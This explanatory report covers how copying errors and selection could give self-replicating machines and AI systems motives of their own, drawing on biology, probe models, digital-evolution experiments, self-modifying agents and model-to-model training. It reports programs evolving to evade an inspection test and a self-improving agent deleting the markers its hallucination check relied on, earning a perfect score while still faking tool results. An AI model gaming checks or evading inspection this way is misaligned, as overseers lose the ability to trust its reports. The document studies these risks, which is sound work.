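Cells limit copying errors by checking and repairing new DNA rather than by majority voting. The enzyme that copies DNA adds the wrong base (one of the four chemical letters) about once in 100,000. It checks each base as it goes and removes most of its mistakes, lowering the rate to about one in 10 million. Other enzymes then find and correct mismatched bases. In the bacterium *E. coli*, about two errors remain in every 10 billion bases. Its genome has 4.6 million bases, so roughly one division in a thousand produces a new mutation.

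Repair is difficult for a cell because DNA has only two strands. When they disagree, one of them must be wrong, but there is no third copy to show which. *E. coli* solves this by waiting some time after copying before it adds chemical marks to the new strand. Until then, the unmarked strand is the new one and probably contains the mistake.

DNA copying is accurate enough for a bacterium, but not for a large machine blueprint. Each base holds two bits, so a blueprint of 10^12 bits would need 500 billion bases, about 80 times as many as a human cell contains. If it were copied as accurately as *E. coli* copies its DNA, each copy would have about 100 new errors. Nine-way voting would be about 10^18 times more accurate per bit, if its assumptions held. Forethought similarly points out that biological viruses evolve because they copy themselves imperfectly, but that error correction could remove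 nearly all such variation from software, including computer viruses.

Cells build their repair enzymes from instructions in the same DNA that the enzymes protect. Bacteria that lose the enzymes for fixing mismatched letters mutate at least a hundred times as fast, and their descendants inherit the defect. A replicator's voting software would likewise be part of its own blueprint. If a fault switched off voting, each new blueprint would have a million errors and the lineage would almost certainly die out. A partial failure could be more dangerous. If a lineage compared three copies instead of nine, each new blueprint would have about three errors, few enough for many of the machines to keep working and reproducing. People might not notice for many generations unless machines outside the lineage checked its blueprints.

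### Perfect copies of a bad blueprint

Error correction preserves a blueprint as it was written, including any mistakes in it. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, carried two identical navigation computers, one as a backup. Both ran software from the slower Ariane 4 that couldn't handle a number as large as the new rocket's horizontal speed. The backup shut down first, the main computer followed within a tenth of a second for the same reason, and the rocket broke up. Neither computer had a copying error, so adding more identical computers would not have prevented the failure.

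Error correction can preserve bad goals as well as good ones. Formation Research, a group that studies the risk of permanent bad outcomes, accepts Forethought's argument about preservation but worries that an oppressive regime run by AI could preserve its aims just as well. Regimes led by people change at least somewhat when a new leader takes over. The group suggests restarting such systems regularly or deliberately adding errors, such as random noise in the numbers that make up a neural network. It concedes that the noise would probably make the system worse at everything. Adding noise would be a poor choice for a system that supplies drinking water, because random changes are much more likely to break it than to improve its aims.

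A better safeguard is to let people correct the blueprint, but anyone who can change all nine copies to fix a mistake can also change them to introduce one. Voting would then protect the new version as firmly as it had protected the old one.

Forethought points out that error correction ensures that data is stored correctly and programs run correctly, but not that the results will be predictable, since an AI system can run exactly as written and still change its goals as it learns. Error correction also doesn't prevent manufacturing errors. A factory with a worn lathe can read the blueprint correctly and still make a robot arm 2 millimetres too short. To catch this error, the system would have to measure the finished arm.

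## How could copying errors give machines motives of their own?

A copying error could give a machine a new motive in a single step by changing the priorities of software that already makes plans. One such machine would do little harm, but the change could be dangerous if it spread. That is likely only if the altered machine still works, passes the change to its copies, and leaves more copies than ordinary machines do.

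If copying is nearly perfect, as nine-way voting could make it, the machines stay as their designers made them. If errors build up faster than anything removes them, the machines get worse until they can no longer copy themselves, leaving people without support. Between these extremes, machines with errors still work well enough to reproduce, and selection acts on the differences between them. Only this kind of evolution could replace the original machines with others that work towards something else.

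### Breakdown with a perfect blueprint

A line of self-replicating machines can break down even if its blueprint is always copied correctly. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, considers space probes that would land on an asteroid, mine it, and build copies that fly on to other stars. A probe's tools cut, weld and weigh with limited precision. If they are slightly inaccurate, the next probe's tools will be slightly worse, and the errors can grow with each generation.

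Kowald describes this with a deliberately simple model. After n generations, the share of a probe's original function that remains is

S(n) = q^n

and the time it takes to build a copy is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

where S_d is the level at which a probe can no longer build anything. Kowald supposes that each generation loses 5% of its function (q = 0.95), that building stops at 10%, and that the first generation takes 500 years to build a copy.

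| Generation | Function left | Years to build a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 |
| 10 | 60% | 850 |
| 20 | 36% | 1,600 |
| 30 | 21% | 3,700 |
| 40 | 13% | 15,000 |
| 44 | 10.5% | 91,000 |
| 45 | 9.9% | never |

With stars 5 light years apart, the probes would cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000, and they would never get past 225 light years. An infrastructure failing this way would give some warning, because each generation of factories would take longer to build than the last.

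Kowald thinks designers might knowingly choose a probe that copies itself faster but eventually fails. Greater accuracy takes more inspection, more rejected parts and more complicated tools, which slow down copying, and the benefits of endless copying would arrive thousands of years after the designers had died. This argument is weaker for an infrastructure whose owners live beside it and depend on it. But investors competing to double their output every year would face the same trade-off, and their poor tools might harm people decades later.

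Living cells show that breakdown isn't inevitable. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, including those in new ribosomes. They make about one error in 10,000, compared with one in 100 million for DNA copying, according to *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis*. In the 1960s the chemist Leslie Orgel suggested that these errors might lead to more and more errors and cause ageing. But experiments in the 1980s found no significant increase in ribosome errors with age, as *Translation fidelity coevolves with longevity* recounts.

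The reason is that errors can settle at a steady level. Suppose perfect tools would make a share a of parts badly, and each faulty part in the tools adds b faulty parts to what they make. If e is the share of faulty parts in one generation, the share in the next is

e′ = a + b × e

If a is 1% and b is 0.5, the share of faulty parts rises to 2% and stays there. If b is 1.1, nearly every part is faulty after 25 generations. Kowald explains that ribosomes normally work above the critical accuracy, where errors level off, and accepts that engineers could build probes that do the same. A factory could keep b low by measuring every new tool against a fixed standard and rejecting the bad ones.

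### How long a blueprint can selection preserve?

When the errors are in the blueprint itself, selection can remove some of them, because machines with damaged blueprints tend to leave fewer copies. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limits of this in 1971. Suppose a blueprint has L bits and each has a chance μ of coming out wrong in a copy. The chance that the whole copy is right is (1 − μ)^L, which is close to e^(−μL) when μ is small. Now suppose that a machine with the right blueprint leaves s times as many copies as a machine with a damaged one. The right blueprint keeps its place in the population only if s × e^(−μL) is greater than 1, which means that

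L < ln s / μ

*Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics* (2024) gives the limit in this form. With a twofold advantage and an error rate of one in a million, selection can preserve about 690,000 bits, or 87 kilobytes. The 125-gigabyte blueprint in the earlier examples is more than a million times too long. Even a thousandfold advantage raises the limit only to about 7 million bits. Five-way voting, which makes copying more accurate, would raise it to about 7 × 10^16 bits, or 70,000 times the length of that blueprint.

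Copying errors were a harder problem for early life than they are for machines, because designers can give machines error correction from the start. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) estimates that molecules copying themselves without proofreading could preserve sequences of only 100 to 1,000 units. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains that sequences this short couldn't hold the instructions for error-correcting enzymes, and without those enzymes they couldn't get any longer.

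The limit applies only to the parts of a blueprint that affect copying. In *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines*, Musso and Feverati (2011) evolved populations of 300 very simple simulated computers for 50,000 generations, favouring those whose output best matched a target. Changes to instructions that a program never ran had no effect on its score. Each error rate limited how much active code selection could maintain, and the populations evolved towards that limit. More accurate copying may therefore allow a lineage to become more complicated without making it any safer.

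The most worrying case is software that people need but that has no effect on copying. If an error in the controls of a water plant doesn't change how many copies of itself a factory makes, then s is 1, ln s is 0, and selection can't preserve even one bit of those controls. Von Neumann's component D has this weakness because it plays no part in reproduction. Only error correction, or someone who checks the water plant, can keep the controls intact.

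### Survival of the flattest

*Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) explains that when a population crosses the error threshold, the fastest copier may lose its place to a slower one that tolerates errors better, rather than the whole population dying out. Suppose an intricate factory builds three copies in each generation, but only half work as well as the original, leaving 1.5 good copies. A simpler factory builds two, but 90% are good, so it leaves 1.8 and wins. If more accurate copying raised the good shares to 99% and 99.8%, the intricate factory would leave almost three good copies for every two from the simpler one.

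Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because on a graph of reproductive success, a design that tolerates errors sits on a broad plateau instead of a sharp peak. Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011) show in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* that selection still operates beyond the threshold, where it favours the more error-tolerant type. People therefore could not rely on frequent errors to protect them by stopping evolution. If a fault in the water-supply software could also stop a factory from copying itself, a high error rate would favour factories without that software, because less could go wrong in them.

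Bull and colleagues note that in small populations, chance alone will also eventually remove the last undamaged copy, which is then lost for good unless a later error happens to reverse the damage. Unlike living things, machines can easily remedy this by keeping the original blueprint in an archive and copying from it again.

### The Price equation

The scientist George Price found a general formula for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a form equivalent to

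Δz̄ = Cov(f, z) / f̄ + E(z′ − z)

Here z is the trait, f is the number of copies a machine leaves, and a bar means an average over all machines. Cov(f, z) is the covariance, which is positive if machines with more of the trait tend to leave more copies and negative if they tend to leave fewer. In the last term, z′ is the average trait among a machine's copies, and E is an average over parents that counts each one once for every copy it leaves. The average trait changes because some machines leave more copies than others and because copies differ from their parents.

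Let z be the share of its resources that a machine devotes to people. Ordinary machines devote 10% to people and 90% to copying themselves, while mutants devote everything to copying. If the number of copies is proportional to the resources devoted to copying, an ordinary machine makes 0.9 copies for every 1 a mutant makes. Suppose half the machines are mutants, so the average share is 5%. On this scale, the average number of copies is 0.95, and the covariance between copies and z is −0.0025. If copying is exact, the last term is zero, and the average share falls by 0.0025 / 0.95, or 0.26 percentage points, to 4.74%.

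A mutation starts from much lower numbers. The ratio of mutants to ordinary machines grows by a factor of about 1.11 in each generation. If one machine in a billion is a mutant at the start, the two kinds are equally common after ln(10^9) / ln(1/0.9) generations, which is about 197.

| Generation | Share of machines that are mutants | Share of all resources going to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a billion | 10% |
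| 100 | 0.004% | 10% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 9.9% |
| 175 | 9% | 9.1% |
| 197 | 51% | 4.9% |
| 220 | 92% | 0.8% |
| 250 | 99.6% | 0.04% |

Someone watching only the total would notice almost nothing for 150 generations. Most of the loss comes between generations 175 and 220. If a generation takes a year, people would have several decades to react, provided they can still identify the mutants and stop them. Inspecting individual machines would give a much earlier warning.

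The more of their output the machines give people, the faster a mutant that keeps that share for itself can take over. The mutant needs about 2,060 generations to reach half the population if the share is 1%, but only 30 if it is 50%. An economy that had stopped growing to provide for people would be especially vulnerable to such a mutant. In the one-good economy described earlier, factories that had stopped growing could give people eight-ninths of their output. A mutant that kept all its output could copy itself nine times as fast and make up half the population in under ten generations, if it could get enough ore and energy.

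The last term of the equation shows how inspection could prevent this. Suppose inspectors find and repair a share c of the mutant's copies in each generation, and ordinary machines spend a share z on people. The ratio of mutants to ordinary machines is then multiplied by (1 − c) / (1 − z) each generation, so the mutation can't spread if c is greater than z. If ordinary machines spend 10% on people, inspectors have to catch just over a tenth of the mutants in every generation, but if the machines spend eight-ninths, inspectors have to catch almost 90%. The inspections must continue indefinitely, and the mutation must not be able to switch them off.

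The Price equation is always true, but *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) points out that it doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through many rounds of selection. The takeover calculation therefore adds the assumption that the mutant's advantage stays the same for 200 generations. It also assumes that each machine decides how to use its resources and can turn them into copies. If a central planner decides which factories to build, a factory gets no advantage from keeping more steel.

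### Most mutants die out early

A useful mutation can disappear by bad luck while only a few machines have it. A fire might destroy the first mutant factory before it builds anything. The statistician Ronald Fisher analysed this problem in 1922, and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane extended his work. Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, explains that a mutant with a 10% advantage has about an 80% chance of being lost, even in a very large population.

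Fisher's method treats each mutant as the start of a family tree. In a population of constant size, an ordinary machine leaves one surviving copy on average, and the mutant in the example leaves m = 1.11. If the actual number varies at random in the usual way (a Poisson distribution), the chance x that the mutant's line eventually dies out satisfies

x = e^(m(x − 1))

A mutant's line dies out if the mutant leaves no copies or if every copy's line dies out. For m = 1.11, x is 0.81. About a third of such mutants leave no copies.

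Mutants often die out by chance, but this protection depends on random variation that a well-run industry would try to eliminate. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a mutant's approximate chance of survival as 2s/ρ², where s is its advantage and ρ² measures how much the number of copies varies from one machine to another. If factories replace themselves more reliably than animals do, ρ² is smaller and a mutant is more likely to survive. Growth also helps mutants. If ordinary machines leave two surviving copies on average and the mutant leaves 2.2, the mutant's chance of dying out is about 15%, compared with about 80% without growth.

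The supply of new mutants matters much more. Suppose there are a billion machines, and flipping any one of 1,000 particular bits in the blueprint would make a machine keep the people's share for itself. With three-way voting, about three such mutants would appear in every generation, so one would probably survive within a generation or two. With five-way voting, a mutant would appear about once in 100,000 generations, and with nine-way voting, practically never. These rates assume that errors in different copies are independent, but a faulty chip can easily cause the same error in several copies.

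### From trait to motive

Any control rule that leads a machine to leave more copies of itself will tend to spread by selection. For example, a copying error might give a factory a rule to fill its own steel orders before the water company's whenever steel runs short. This trait is hardly a motive, because the factory would have no way of responding if the water company began storing its steel somewhere else. Further errors might add rules for hoarding steel before a shortage or finding other suppliers, and together these could amount to a motive. But each rule would need its own lucky error and many generations to spread.

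Machines that plan could get there much faster. Planning software predicts the results of several possible actions, gives each a score, and chooses the highest. Suppose a factory's planner calculates

score = 10 × (share of people's water delivered) + 1 × (new factories built)

The planner compares two plans. One delivers all the water and builds one factory, for a score of 11. The other delivers half the water and builds three factories, for a score of 8, so the planner chooses the first.

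In the usual format for storing such numbers, a single flipped bit can turn 10 into 2.5. The plan that delivers all the water now scores 3.5, and the plan that delivers half scores 4.25, so the planner will choose to build three factories and deliver half the water. If people then block its usual source of steel, it will compare other ways of getting some, even without a rule about blocked deliveries, because planning software is designed to find ways around obstacles. The copying error changed only the goal that this designed ability serves.

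This is a motive in the sense used here, even though the machine has no wish to reproduce. Harris warns against ascribing intentions to programs that produce their successors mechanically, and the example doesn't assume any. The altered planner's calculation consistently ranks building factories above supplying water. If the new factories inherit the weight of 2.5, their planners will do the same.

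The motive that spreads may be to do something that once helped machines make copies, rather than to make copies. If steel had limited construction for many generations, factories that stockpiled it would have left more copies, and their descendants might keep stockpiling it after it became plentiful. Similarly, many animals seek sugar because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and they will eat it even when it harms them. Even someone who knew exactly why an evolved machine's ancestors had succeeded could therefore find it hard to predict what the machine would do in new conditions.

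### Which errors could do it?

Most random changes to software do nothing or break it. Harris calculates that the number of different programs a terabyte of memory could hold has more than 2 trillion digits, and points out that nearly all of them would crash or run forever without producing anything. A program with a copying error is more likely to work than one picked at random, because it differs only slightly from a program that works. But an error in an instruction is still likely to stop the program or make it useless, and a machine that doesn't work makes no copies of itself.

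Errors in stored numbers are more dangerous because a program with a wrong number usually keeps running. The altered weight in the planner is one example, and a corrupted limit is another. Suppose the blueprint tells a group of factories to stop expanding when there are 1,000 of them. Computers store 1,000 as a string of binary digits, and flipping one of the higher digits can turn it into 1,049,576. Everything else in the factories still works, so they keep building.

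An error in how robots identify other machines could also do great harm. Robots that recycle scrap need a way to recognise machines that are still in use, such as a code that each machine transmits. If an error made a robot reject valid codes, it would treat working machines as scrap. That might give it an advantage, because a working machine contains refined metal and finished parts that would take far more energy to make from ore.

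All three errors redirect or release an ability that the designers built in. Copying errors are much less likely to create a complicated new ability. If a new strategy needed five particular bits to change at once, and each had a one-in-a-million chance, only one copy in 10^30 would have it. Evolution can reach such a strategy in stages if each change is useful by itself, but many combinations of changes are useless until complete. A machine that already plans can devise a strategy without evolution, so errors in its priorities are more worrying than errors in a simpler machine.

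### Would mutants that prey on other machines spread?

Astronomers have debated machines with this kind of identity error for decades as part of the Fermi paradox. If even one civilisation had launched self-replicating probes, they could have reached every star in the galaxy in far less time than the Earth has existed, yet nobody has found any. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) reviews two explanations that depend on mutation. In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested that wise civilisations would never build such probes, because a mutant might multiply without limit. In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that mutants might prey on other probes instead of exploring.

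Wiley thinks engineers could prevent such mutations, and cites the physicist Frank Tipler's proposal to design probes so that any mutant is stillborn. A simple checksum might be enough. He also compares the risk to cancer. Exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion copies, whereas a human body goes through 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, object that a probe would have many parts comparable to cells, as well as complex software. This is a serious flaw, because if each probe had 100,000 such parts, Wiley's margin of safety would disappear. They still agree that the danger wouldn't persuade every civilisation to give up on probes.

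Wiley also argues that predators would struggle to catch their prey, because the original probes fly outwards at full speed and predators that start behind them must also stop to make copies. Predators could still leave part of the galaxy unexplored, which Wiley calls a "predator shadow", or even confine the originals if enough mutants arose all around them. But they couldn't catch probes heading the other way until those probes reached the galaxy's edge. Distance would not protect an infrastructure on Earth in this way, because its machines would share the same mines, roads and power lines.

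To find out what happens when predators do reach their prey, researchers have used the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use to model predators and prey such as foxes and rabbits. If x is the number of original machines and y the number of mutants, then

dx/dt = αx(1 − x/K) − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

The originals multiply at a rate α until they approach K, the number that local resources can support. Mutants destroy them at a rate that depends on how often the two meet. The mutants multiply by consuming originals and break down at a rate γ.

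*Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) applied these equations to a network of 500 stars, with probes of both kinds travelling between them. The populations sometimes rose and fell in cycles and sometimes settled down, but large numbers of the original probes survived, so Forgan concluded that predators can't explain why nobody has seen any probes. However, in one test case with a single star, the population settles at 1,000 originals where resources could support 20,000. An infrastructure that lost 95% of its working machines would probably fail to support most of the people who depended on it.

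The originals survive in Forgan's model because the mutants starve when originals become scarce. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, think this is unrealistic, because a mutant that can no longer recognise other probes should still be able to mine asteroids. They add a term, Ay, for the copies that mutants make from raw materials, and another for new mutations. If A is greater than γ, the mutants keep multiplying even when there are no originals left to consume. Once mutants destroy the originals faster than the originals can reproduce, the originals decline to extinction and the mutants spread in their place, even if the mutation happens only once.

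Chen and colleagues' assumption suits an infrastructure better, because a robot that mistook its neighbours for scrap could probably still use ore. But neither model estimates how likely such a mutant is to arise or allows the originals, or anyone else, to fight back.

Chen and colleagues also consider a "kill code" that would stop a probe from gathering resources if it could no longer recognise its own kind. They advise against it because linking the two abilities makes it more likely that one error will affect both, and might produce a mutant that can feed only on other probes. Such mutants would hold down the total number of probes, whereas mutants that can also mine would replace the originals and keep spreading. The advice is sensible for someone who wants the galaxy full of probes of any kind, but someone who wants the original machines to survive might prefer the kill code, because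 mutants that can feed only on the originals are less likely to wipe them out.

Predators would also be easier to notice than mutants that simply stop serving people. A robot that dismantles a working pump leaves an obvious gap, and the pump's owners could start looking for the cause that day. But a factory that keeps an extra tenth of its output may look no different from one with an old furnace or poor ore.

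## What have experiments with evolving programs, robots and AI models shown?

Nobody has run a self-copying industry, but since about 1990 researchers have watched simpler systems copy, vary and compete. Self-copying programs have evolved parasites, and one population evolved ways to evade an inspection meant to hold it back. Robots under selection have mostly stopped revealing where food is. Selection produced these results quickly because the experimenters had deliberately added frequent copying errors. Today's AI models also have some unwanted aims, but those come from training.

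### Parasites in Tierra

In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself, and released it into a simulated computer called Tierra. Tierra flipped random bits in its memory and occasionally made copying errors, so some programs differed from their parents. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, mostly the oldest and the most error-prone. Ray set no goal and gave no scores. A program spread if it made copies faster than the reaper deleted them.

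Shorter programs soon evolved because they took less time to copy. One, with 45 instructions, had lost its copying code and reproduced by running a neighbour's, which Tierra's rules allowed. These parasites multiplied while hosts were common and declined when hosts became scarce. Later, some hosts evolved resistance, and others took the processing time of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves. Eventually a program of only 22 instructions could copy itself without help.

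Tierra resembles a machine economy in one important way, since nobody chose which programs would spread. The parasite also shows that losing an ability can be an advantage when neighbours supply it. A factory could gain the same advantage if it stopped making bearings and took them from other factories. But Tierra's programs had no job to do for anyone, and nothing in their world had to be mined or repaired. Ray had also designed a small programming language in which programs often still run after a random change. Ordinary software breaks much more easily, as Farmer and Belin noted of computer viruses.

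### Which replicators can evolve?

Avida, which dates from 1993, is a similar system in which programs can also earn extra processing time by doing logical calculations. This makes them a little more like machines that work as well as reproduce. In most Avida experiments, people wrote the first program, and its descendants might have evolved easily only because that program was well designed.

In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) tested replicators that nobody had designed. They generated 3 billion random programs of 8, 15 or 30 instructions and found 170 that could copy themselves and whose copies could do the same. They then let each evolve for 1,000 generations in a population of 3,600, where about one division in ten introduced a wrong instruction. Most of the 170 more than doubled their reproductive success. About 3% did not, and LaBar and colleagues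 call these evolutionarily sterile.

A sterile replicator would suit an infrastructure, but it would be hard to identify from blueprints. According to LaBar and colleagues, the only way to tell whether an Avida program will copy itself is, in general, to run it. Sterility in one environment is also weak evidence of sterility in another. When they rewarded logical calculations, all 58 of the random replicators with 15 instructions evolved at least one new ability in at least one of ten runs. The standard ancestor, written by a person, did so in only one of ten runs and was the least adaptable of all. This result is encouraging for designers, but it comes from only one design.

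The random replicators also had a fault that error correction might miss. None of those with 15 or 30 instructions could copy itself exactly, even after the experimenters switched off all random errors, because their copying instructions skipped or repeated parts of the program. A machine with a similar flaw in its blueprint would make bad copies even when it followed its instructions correctly. Checking each copy against a checksum of the original design would still catch the errors.

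### Programs that passed inspection

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, once tried to stop a population of programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The population's copying speed stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment used different inputs from the main one, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test inputs.

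Ofria then gave the test the same kind of inputs as the main environment. Programs evolved that used their faster methods at random, so some passed the test by luck. He finally succeeded by measuring copying speed in the main population and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors had.

This story comes from a 2020 collection of anecdotes about digital evolution by Joel Lehman and colleagues, so it isn't a controlled experiment. The programs were far too simple to know that anyone was testing them. Any fast program that happened to stop copying itself in the test survived, and its descendants inherited the response.

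Ofria's experiment reveals a weakness in the inspection scheme described earlier, where a mutant can't spread if inspectors catch a large enough share of its copies. That calculation treats the share as fixed, but in Ofria's population selection reduced it, because inspection gave an advantage to the mutants it failed to detect. Inspectors of a machine industry would do better to measure how much water and steel each factory delivers in normal operation than to rely on a special test.

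### Robots that stopped signalling

Dario Floreano, Laurent Keller, Sara Mitri and colleagues in Switzerland evolved the simple neural networks that controlled small wheeled robots. A string of a few hundred bits set the strengths of the connections in each robot's network. The robots worked in groups of ten and could emit a blue light that the others could see. After each round, software picked the robots with the highest scores, mixed their bit strings, flipped a few bits at random and loaded the results into the next generation. No robot built or copied another, and most of the evolution took place in simulation.

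In a 2007 experiment, robots gained points near a food source and lost points near a poison source that looked the same from a distance. The researchers varied how similar the robots in a group were, and whether the software selected individuals or whole groups. After 500 generations, helpful signalling had evolved wherever group members were near-copies or the software selected whole groups. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they evolved to emit blue light far from the food. This misled the others, because robots were still attracted to blue light in 17 of 20 repeats.

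In a 2009 experiment, competing robots had one task, which was to find food. At first they flashed at random, but they gathered at the food, so the light was brightest there and attracted more robots. Crowding put robots that revealed the food's position at a disadvantage, and within about 50 generations robots were flashing much less near it. By generation 500, about 60% never flashed near the food, while about 10% still did so most of the time. Signalling never disappeared, because as fewer robots flashed near the food, the light became a less useful guide to it and robots gained less by not flashing there.

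The robots did not intend to deceive anyone, and their neural networks were too small to represent what another robot knew. Reports from factories that compete for ore could still become unreliable in the same way. The 2007 experiment suggests giving competing machines the same blueprint or rewarding them as a group as a remedy. That should make the machines more helpful to each other, but people are not in the group, and the experiment did not reward robots for helping anyone outside it.

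### Agents that rewrite their own code

Random errors are no longer the only source of variation in these experiments. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which AI agents, programs that use a language model to edit software, deliberately change their own code. The agents modify copies of their Python code, but the language model they rely on stays the same.

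The system keeps an archive that begins with one agent. It picks a parent, favouring agents that score well on programming tests and have few offspring. The parent studies its own test records, proposes an improvement and writes it into a new version of its code. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it, much as errors in von Neumann's constructor or copier disappear from a lineage.

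After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent fixed 50% of a set of faults taken from real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second test covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were ones a human programmer might make, such as letting the agent view part of a file instead of all of it. The changes also worked with other language models, so they were not specific to the quirks of one.

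In a separate run, the researchers tried to reduce a common fault in which an agent reports the results of tools it never used. Their check relied on markers in the agent's records that showed when it had used a tool. One descendant removed the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. It got a perfect score because the check could no longer detect the false reports, which had not stopped.

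Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of malicious behaviour, and the agents could not alter the rule for choosing parents or leave their isolated computers. Of the ways a machine economy could change, the experiment most resembles deliberate redesign. Ofria's programs got past a check only through lucky mutations, whereas an agent that can read and write code can find the relevant lines and change them in one step. If an industry's machines could do this, random copying errors would be a minor concern.

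Researchers have let other systems control more of the process. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two more systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

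*Dalek* (Xie, 2026) describes agent software that follows von Neumann's plan, with a constructor, a copier, a controller and a description. Von Neumann's plan also included another component, D, which took no part in reproduction. In Dalek, D contains a language model and a compiler, which write new abilities into the description for later generations to inherit. They can also rewrite the constructor, the copier and the software that runs the whole machine. A change in D could therefore alter how the machine reproduces, which von Neumann's design ruled out. Dalek is far from closure because it runs on ordinary computers and calls a language model over a network.

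### Faster search towards the wrong target

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model, not an experiment, to compare three ways a population can adapt after its environment changes. Under Darwinian evolution, each individual keeps the behaviour it inherits, and better behaviours spread by selection. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learn. Under agent-directed evolution, individuals choose how many variants of themselves to generate, then test them and keep the best.

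In the model, there are two possible actions. One succeeds with probability p in each generation and the other succeeds the rest of the time, and individuals that choose the wrong one leave no copies. If a share f of a lineage chooses the first action, its long-run growth falls short of the best possible by

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The best choice is f = p. If the first action succeeds 90% of the time, 90% of the lineage should choose it. A lineage that always chose it would be wiped out the first time it failed. If only half choose it, R is 0.37, which means the lineage typically shrinks by 31% relative to the best lineage in every generation.

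Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if few individuals start with the right behaviour. Lamarckian adaptation avoids this delay because every individual can learn, and agent-directed adaptation is faster still if the learning works well. But if the agents' own test treats 60% as the ideal, they will quickly settle there and lose 20% relative to the best lineage in each generation. Trying more variants only gets them there sooner. Lo and Zhao show that natural selection between lineages can eventually correct this, though perhaps slowly.

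This correction is only partly reassuring, because the right behaviour in this model is by definition the one that makes a lineage grow fastest. If a faulty test led factories to supply more water than was best for their own growth, the same process would reduce the supply.

### Training a successor is not copying a file

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer can copy exactly. But developers also train new models on text written by older ones. The new model gets samples of the older model's behaviour instead of its weights, so anything the samples leave out may be lost. A checksum can't show whether the important behaviour has been passed on, because the new model's weights are meant to be different.

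In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second model on the first one's output, and continued in the same way. When given the start of a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Errors had built up from one model to the next, which the researchers called model collapse. Selection played no part, because each model had only one successor.

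When models are trained on the outputs of earlier models, they tend to lose rare knowledge first. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's outputs is about how to shut down a reactor in an emergency, and its successor is trained on a thousand outputs. There is a 37% chance that none of them will mention the shutdown. The successor then won't learn the procedure, and neither will any model trained only on the successor's outputs. The same kind of random drift can remove a good pump design when there are few factories.

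The remedy is to keep the original data. Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when every generation also trained on a tenth of it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models didn't collapse if developers added the new text to the old instead of replacing it. In a more recent experiment, described by Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Roe and colleagues (2026) restarted from the same original model each time and tracked seven traits. These usually faded or held steady. In the few runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

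### Traits hidden in numbers

Training on another model's output can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a "teacher" model told to love owls produced lists of numbers. The researchers removed anything that wasn't a number and used the rest to train a "student", which started as the same model without the instruction. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

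The same method passed on harmful behaviour. A student model became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's mathematical reasoning, even though the researchers had kept only answers that were correct and looked harmless. But traits generally passed only between models that had the same starting point.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. In its simplest form, let Δ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The outputs of the two models then differ by JΔ. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, and the part of that movement that points towards the teacher is proportional to

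Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also brings it closer to the teacher's animal preferences. If the models started from different weights, the same change could have an unrelated effect.

Vo and colleagues continued the process for ten generations. They trained a model to prefer owls, used numbers it generated to train a fresh copy of the original model, used that model's numbers to train the next, and so on. The first models mentioned owls in every answer to a set of questions about choosing an animal. The share fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students, then by about a tenth of its value per generation, to 21.1% in the tenth. The original model, before any of this training, never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The researchers had chosen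 two of the three lineages because most of their outputs were usable, so other lineages might well lose the trait sooner.

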